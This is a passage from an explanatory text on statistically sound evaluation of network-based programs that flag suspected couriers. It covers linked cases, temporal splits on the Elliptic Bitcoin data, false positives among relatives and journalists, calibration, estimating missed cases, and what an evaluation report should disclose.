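Ties also reduce the number of independent cases in a test, which makes chance patterns look like real ones. In *Linkage and Autocorrelation Cause Feature Selection Bias in Relational Learning*, Jensen and Neville (2002) demonstrated this with 1,383 films released in the United States between 1995 and 2000. The task was to predict whether a film took more than $2 million in its opening weekend. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers in effect flipped a coin for every film, studio, actor, director and producer. A program then picked whichever of the five sets of coin flips best matched the films' takings.

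Coin flips cannot predict takings, so each set should have won about 20% of the trials, but the studios' coin flips won 74.2%. The sample had only 128 studios, and films from the same studio tended to do similarly well. If a few successful studios happened to get heads, heads seemed to predict success for many films. When Jensen and Neville shuffled the takings, so that films from one studio no longer had similar takings, the studios' share fell to 21.4%.

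They estimated that, for judging a fact about studios, the 1,383 films were equivalent to only about 36 independent cases. They think this is almost certainly too low, since it is less than the number of studios, but even that number, 128, is under a tenth of 1,383. The effective sample shrinks this much only when films in the same group are alike and some groups contain many films. Films by the same director were even more alike than films from the same studio, but few directors had made many of them, so for facts about directors the sample was equivalent to about 1,164 independent cases.

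If a program finds that couriers tend to come from villages with a bus station, and its data cover 1,000 suspects from 12 villages, the evidence is closer to 12 independent cases than to 1,000. An evaluation should therefore report the number of separate families, villages and rings in the data as well as the number of people.

The same problem affects comparisons between two programs. Researchers often draw several random test sets from one network, score both programs on each, and use a t-test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. At the usual 5% level, two equally good programs should appear to differ in 5% of such comparisons. *Correcting Bias in Statistical Tests for Network Classifier Evaluation* (Wang, Neville and colleagues, 2011) cites experiments in which they appeared to differ up to 50% of the time. Because the random test sets overlap, their results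 vary less than results from separate networks would, so the t-test underestimates how large a difference chance could produce.

Network cross-validation, which some of the same researchers developed, removes the overlap. With 1,000 people, it could work as follows:

1. Divide everyone into ten separate test sets of 100.
2. For the first test set, choose some of the other 900 people, say 300, whose labels the program may see.
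3. Hide the labels of the remaining 700 and have the program infer them all together, because people in the test set may have ties to the other 600.
4. Count errors only among the 100 people in the test set.
5. Repeat this for the other nine test sets, then compare the two programs' ten scores.

Each person now counts in exactly one score, but the comparison is more likely to miss a real difference. Wang and colleagues therefore propose keeping the random test sets instead and using a formula to add back the missing variation.

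Network cross-validation does not prevent leakage, because people in the test set can still have ties to people whose labels the program has seen. This kind of test is appropriate if the police will use the program to fill in gaps in the same network, but it doesn't show how well the program would do on a new one.

### Later periods and other networks

Police will use a program on events that happen after its training, so the test data should also come from a later period than the training data. Weber and colleagues did this with the Elliptic data, which consist of 49 snapshots about two weeks apart. They trained models on the first 34 snapshots and tested them on the last 15. At the 43rd snapshot, a dark market (an online market for illegal goods) suddenly closed, and every method performed poorly from then on. Even a random forest retrained after each snapshot, with correct labels for all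 the data so far, could not reliably find new illicit transactions.

A single average for the whole test period would hide this failure, so an evaluation should report each period separately. Maganti's counts for each snapshot show that the illicit share of labelled transactions fell from 11.1% just before the closure to 1.8% just after it, and later to 0.3% (three of 960). Maganti attributes the failure mainly to this fall, because a model trained on periods with many illicit transactions sets its threshold in the wrong place for a period with few. But the models had still not recovered in the last snapshot, when the share was back up to 11.8%, so the illicit transactions themselves had probably changed too.

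*Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics* (Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen, November 2026) shows how much the choice of period can matter. It re-evaluates an extension of the data with labels for about 265,000 addresses. The extension's published split into training and test sets ignores dates. Liang and colleagues instead trained models on addresses that first appeared by 18 March 2017 and tested them on addresses that first appeared later that year. The table compares a random forest with logistic regression, a much simpler method. F1 combines precision and recall into one number.

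| Test | Random forest: precision | Random forest: recall | Random forest: F1 | Logistic regression: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published division | 92% | 79% | 0.846 | 0.110 |
| Later addresses | 38% | 20% | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| Later addresses, with no later information in the training data | 41% | 23% | 0.291 | 0.285 |

The random forest lost about two-thirds of its F1 score, along with its advantage over the simpler method. The share of illicit addresses was almost the same in the training period (5.4%) and the test period (5.3%), so a lower base rate cannot explain the drop. Under the published split, the random forest could learn what illicit activity looked like in a particular month and then recognise it in other addresses from the same month.

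The last row of the table covers a second kind of leak, in which the description of a past event includes later information. Elliptic computed its original address statistics on a single date after the test period had ended, so the description of a 2016 transaction reflects what its addresses did later. Similarly, a police file might count a suspect's contacts using calls made after the arrest. The remedy is to compute every item using only the data available when the program would have had to make its prediction. This correction changed little in Liang and colleagues' data, because most addresses were active only briefly and it affected just 1.45% of the training addresses.

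In Maganti's comparison, a random forest beat every graph neural network. The comparison used Elliptic's original features, so it has this second leak. Maganti also used scores on the test data to decide when to stop training the neural networks. An evaluator should use a third set of cases for this decision, because otherwise the test data influence the model. But this mistake favoured the neural networks, so it cannot explain why they did worse.

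An evaluator who tests the program on data from a later period is still testing it only on the network it learned from. To find out whether a program trained on one trafficking group can find couriers in another, the evaluator needs data on a group from a separate investigation, preferably in another city, where people may form ties for different reasons.

### Testing on people with similar contacts

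A program can easily clear random members of the public, because most of them have no contact with the group. It has more difficulty with people such as relatives, journalists, lawyers and aid workers, who have much the same contacts as a courier but for other reasons. They are so few that a high error rate among them hardly affects the overall error rate.

Consider again the city of one million people with 100 couriers, where a program wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. The errors might be distributed like this:

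| Group | People without the role | Share the program flags | Number it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couriers' relatives | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Journalists, lawyers and aid workers who deal with the group | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Shopkeepers, drivers and others who serve its members | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| Everyone else | 998,900 | 0.07% | 660 |
| Total | 999,900 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The evaluator should report the false positive rate for each group, not only the total. The total is accurate, but a courier's sister could not learn from it that her own chance of being on the list is one in two.

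A stricter test matches each known courier with people who have about as many calls to Anton, as many contacts and similar travel, but who the police have confirmed play a different role. If the program's AUC among these people is close to 0.5, it detects contact with the group but doesn't distinguish roles within it. Such a test might have shown the NSA that SKYNET would mistake a reporter who travels to meet militants for a courier. It can't measure precision, because the evaluator chooses how many people without the role to include. Collecting the comparison group also needs care, since a file of journalists who talk to traffickers is itself sensitive.

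### Measuring the list that investigators will use

AUC describes the whole ranking, but investigators check only the people at the top. Suppose ten of 10,000 people are couriers, and the police have time to check 100.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the ten couriers rank | 201st to 210th | Five at the very top, five about halfway down |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Couriers among the top 100 | 0 | 5 |
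| Precision in the top 100 | 0% | 5% |
| Recall in the top 100 | 0% | 50% |

Program A has an excellent AUC because each courier outranks 98% of the other people. But the remaining 2% are 200 people who rank above each courier, and the police can check only 100, so they would find no couriers. With Program B, they would find five. Similarly, in real data, one version of Maganti's graph neural network had an AUC of 0.85, but only 18% of the transactions it flagged were illicit.

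The most useful figure is usually precision at capacity, the precision among the highest-scoring people investigators have the capacity to check. If they can check 50 people a week, the evaluator should take the top 50 from each week of the test period. Taking the 2,600 highest scores from the whole year instead could fill the list with people from a few busy weeks and hide the weeks in which the program found nobody.

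Officers may also read a score as a probability, which is safe only if the program is well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the people with a score of 20% hold the role, and so on for other scores. AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how people are ranked, and halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged. To check calibration, the evaluator groups people by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its members who hold the role. For one of Maganti's models, the average gap was 28 percentage points. A standard correction that rescales all the scores together reduced it by only 0.2 points.

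A model also loses its calibration when the base rate changes. If nothing else has changed, this formula corrects it:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

The Elliptic training data contained 3,462 illicit and 26,432 lawful transactions. The snapshot with the fewest illicit transactions contained 3 illicit and 957 lawful ones. A transaction scored at 50% has odds of 1, so its corrected odds are (3/957) / (3,462/26,432), or about 0.024, which is about a 2% chance of being illicit. In live use, investigators would not know the new base rate in advance and would have to estimate it by checking a sample. The formula would also fail if illicit transactions had begun to look different, as they probably did after the dark market closed.

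### Errors that affect whole families

If a program wrongly flags one member of a family because of a shared phone or address, it will often flag the others too. Wang and colleagues show that such linked errors make a measured error rate less certain. Suppose the test covers 200 families of five, and the errors of any two relatives have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the measured error rate is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be for 1,000 unrelated people. With an error rate of 10%, the margin of error grows from 1.9 to 3.2 percentage points.

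Evaluators can allow for correlation within families, without knowing how strong it is, by resampling whole families. They draw families at random from the test data, allowing repeats, until they have as many as the original data contained, then recalculate the error rate. Repeating this many times shows how much the rate varies. Drawing individuals instead would break up the families and make the error rate look more certain than it is.

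A program that wrongly flags one person in each of 100 families has the same false positive rate as one that wrongly flags all five members of 20 families, but the harm differs. In the second case, the police may search a home and question everyone in it, and any relative who tries to vouch for another is also a suspect. The report should therefore state how many families the errors affect, and in how many of them the program flagged every member.

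### Estimating how many people the program missed

An agency can start auditing a program already in use by checking a random sample of 300 people the program flagged, as Israeli officers reportedly did with several hundred of Lavender's results. This can give a good estimate of precision but not of recall.

Checking people the program did not flag works badly when the role is rare. If *n* randomly chosen people include no role-holders, the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the value of *p* for which:

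(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*

If the police check 3,000 unflagged people and find no couriers, they can conclude only that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged people are couriers. In a city of one million, that allows for almost 1,000 missed couriers, although the city has only 100 in total. If the program had missed 50 of them, a sample of 3,000 would still contain none about 86% of the time. To show that the program had missed no more than about ten, the police would have to check 300,000 unflagged people.

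The same rule applies to small comparison groups. If a program flags none of 60 journalists in a test, its actual false positive rate for journalists could still be as high as 5%.

A better way to estimate recall is to use role-holders discovered by other means. Suppose random customs searches catch 40 couriers, and the program had already flagged 22 of them. Its recall is then about 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 70%. If the searches depend on the program's output or on the suspects' contacts, they will tend to catch the couriers the program detects most easily, and the estimate will be too high. Even with independent searches, it will be too high if couriers who avoid phones are also good at avoiding customs.

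The police can also concentrate their checks just below the threshold, where most of the missed couriers should be if the scores are informative. Suppose they check a random 1,000 of the 10,000 people ranked immediately below it and find three couriers. They can then estimate that the 10,000 include about 30 couriers, with a plausible range of about 6 to 88. A smaller sample from further down the ranking would help show whether the program gives some kinds of courier very low scores, but it would be too small to estimate how many there are.

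When neither method is practical, an evaluator can add invented couriers to the records and see whether the program finds them. The result applies only to couriers who behave as the evaluator imagined. Provost and Macskassy's tests of their program on simulated worlds have the same limitation.

### Checking whether the ties add anything

A model that uses a network may do well for reasons unrelated to the network. The evaluator should therefore compare it with one that has the same information about each person but no ties. Weber and colleagues made this kind of comparison with a random forest. Its F1 score was 0.694 with what they called local features, 0.788 when they added summaries of neighbouring transactions, and 0.796 when they also added the output of a graph neural network.

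The ties therefore seem to have helped, mostly through simple summaries. But Šafář and colleagues later found that only 21 of the 94 local features describe the transaction alone. The rest summarise what its addresses did in other transactions. The first model thus already used some network information, so the true gain from ties could be larger than measured. It could also be smaller, because the summaries of neighbours may draw on later transactions.

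Maganti made the comparison fairer by training two neural networks with the same design and removing every tie from the data for one of them. Maganti then gave a random forest the original features and the output of one network or the other. Its F1 score was 0.680 without the ties and 0.699 with them, but 0.823 with the original features alone. Without this last, simplest test, adding the ties would have looked worthwhile.

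A test with random ties can show what kind of network information the program uses. The evaluator picks two ties at random, such as Anton–Berta and Carl–Greta, and replaces them with Anton–Greta and Carl–Berta. After many such swaps, everyone has the same number of contacts as before, but the contacts are random. If the program does just as well on the rewired network, it relies only on how many contacts people have. If it does worse, who the contacts are matters. Maganti's version of the test kept only the total number of ties, so it also changed how many ties each transaction had, which makes its result harder to interpret.

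### What a report should state

Error rates alone do not show whether a program is good enough to use, because a missed courier and a wrongly accused shopkeeper do different kinds of harm. If the agency can put the two costs on one scale, acting on a flag is worthwhile when:

probability that the person holds the role > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wasted background check, the check is worthwhile once the probability reaches about 1%. An arrest requires a probability of at least 91% if a wrongful arrest is ten times as bad as a missed courier. The agency should publish the ratios it uses, because the people who choose them are rarely harmed by a false flag.

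People also need a way to contest a label, and a successful challenge has to change the scores that were based on that label. If Berta shows that she is not a courier, the agency must remove her as a seed and recalculate her contacts' scores. Otherwise, her contact Iris will remain under suspicion because of a label that has been withdrawn.

A report on an evaluation should state:

- the exact role, and the evidence behind each label, including whether any of it came from contacts or from the program
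- how many people had no label, and how the evaluation counted them
- how the evaluator separated training and test cases, with the number of separate families, rings and investigations on each side
- the dates of both sets, and the results for each later period and for any network the program had not seen
- precision and recall at the number of people investigators can check, with margins of error that allow for linked people
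- the expected base rate in use, and how well the scores match real probabilities at that rate
- false positive rates for relatives, journalists, lawyers, aid workers and others with similar contacts, and the number of whole families flagged
- how the evaluator estimated misses, and which kinds of role-holder the method could not find
- the results without ties and with random ties
- what happens to a person after a flag, and the assumed cost of each kind of error
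- how a person can learn of a label, see the evidence and contest it, and how the agency corrects other people's scores afterwards
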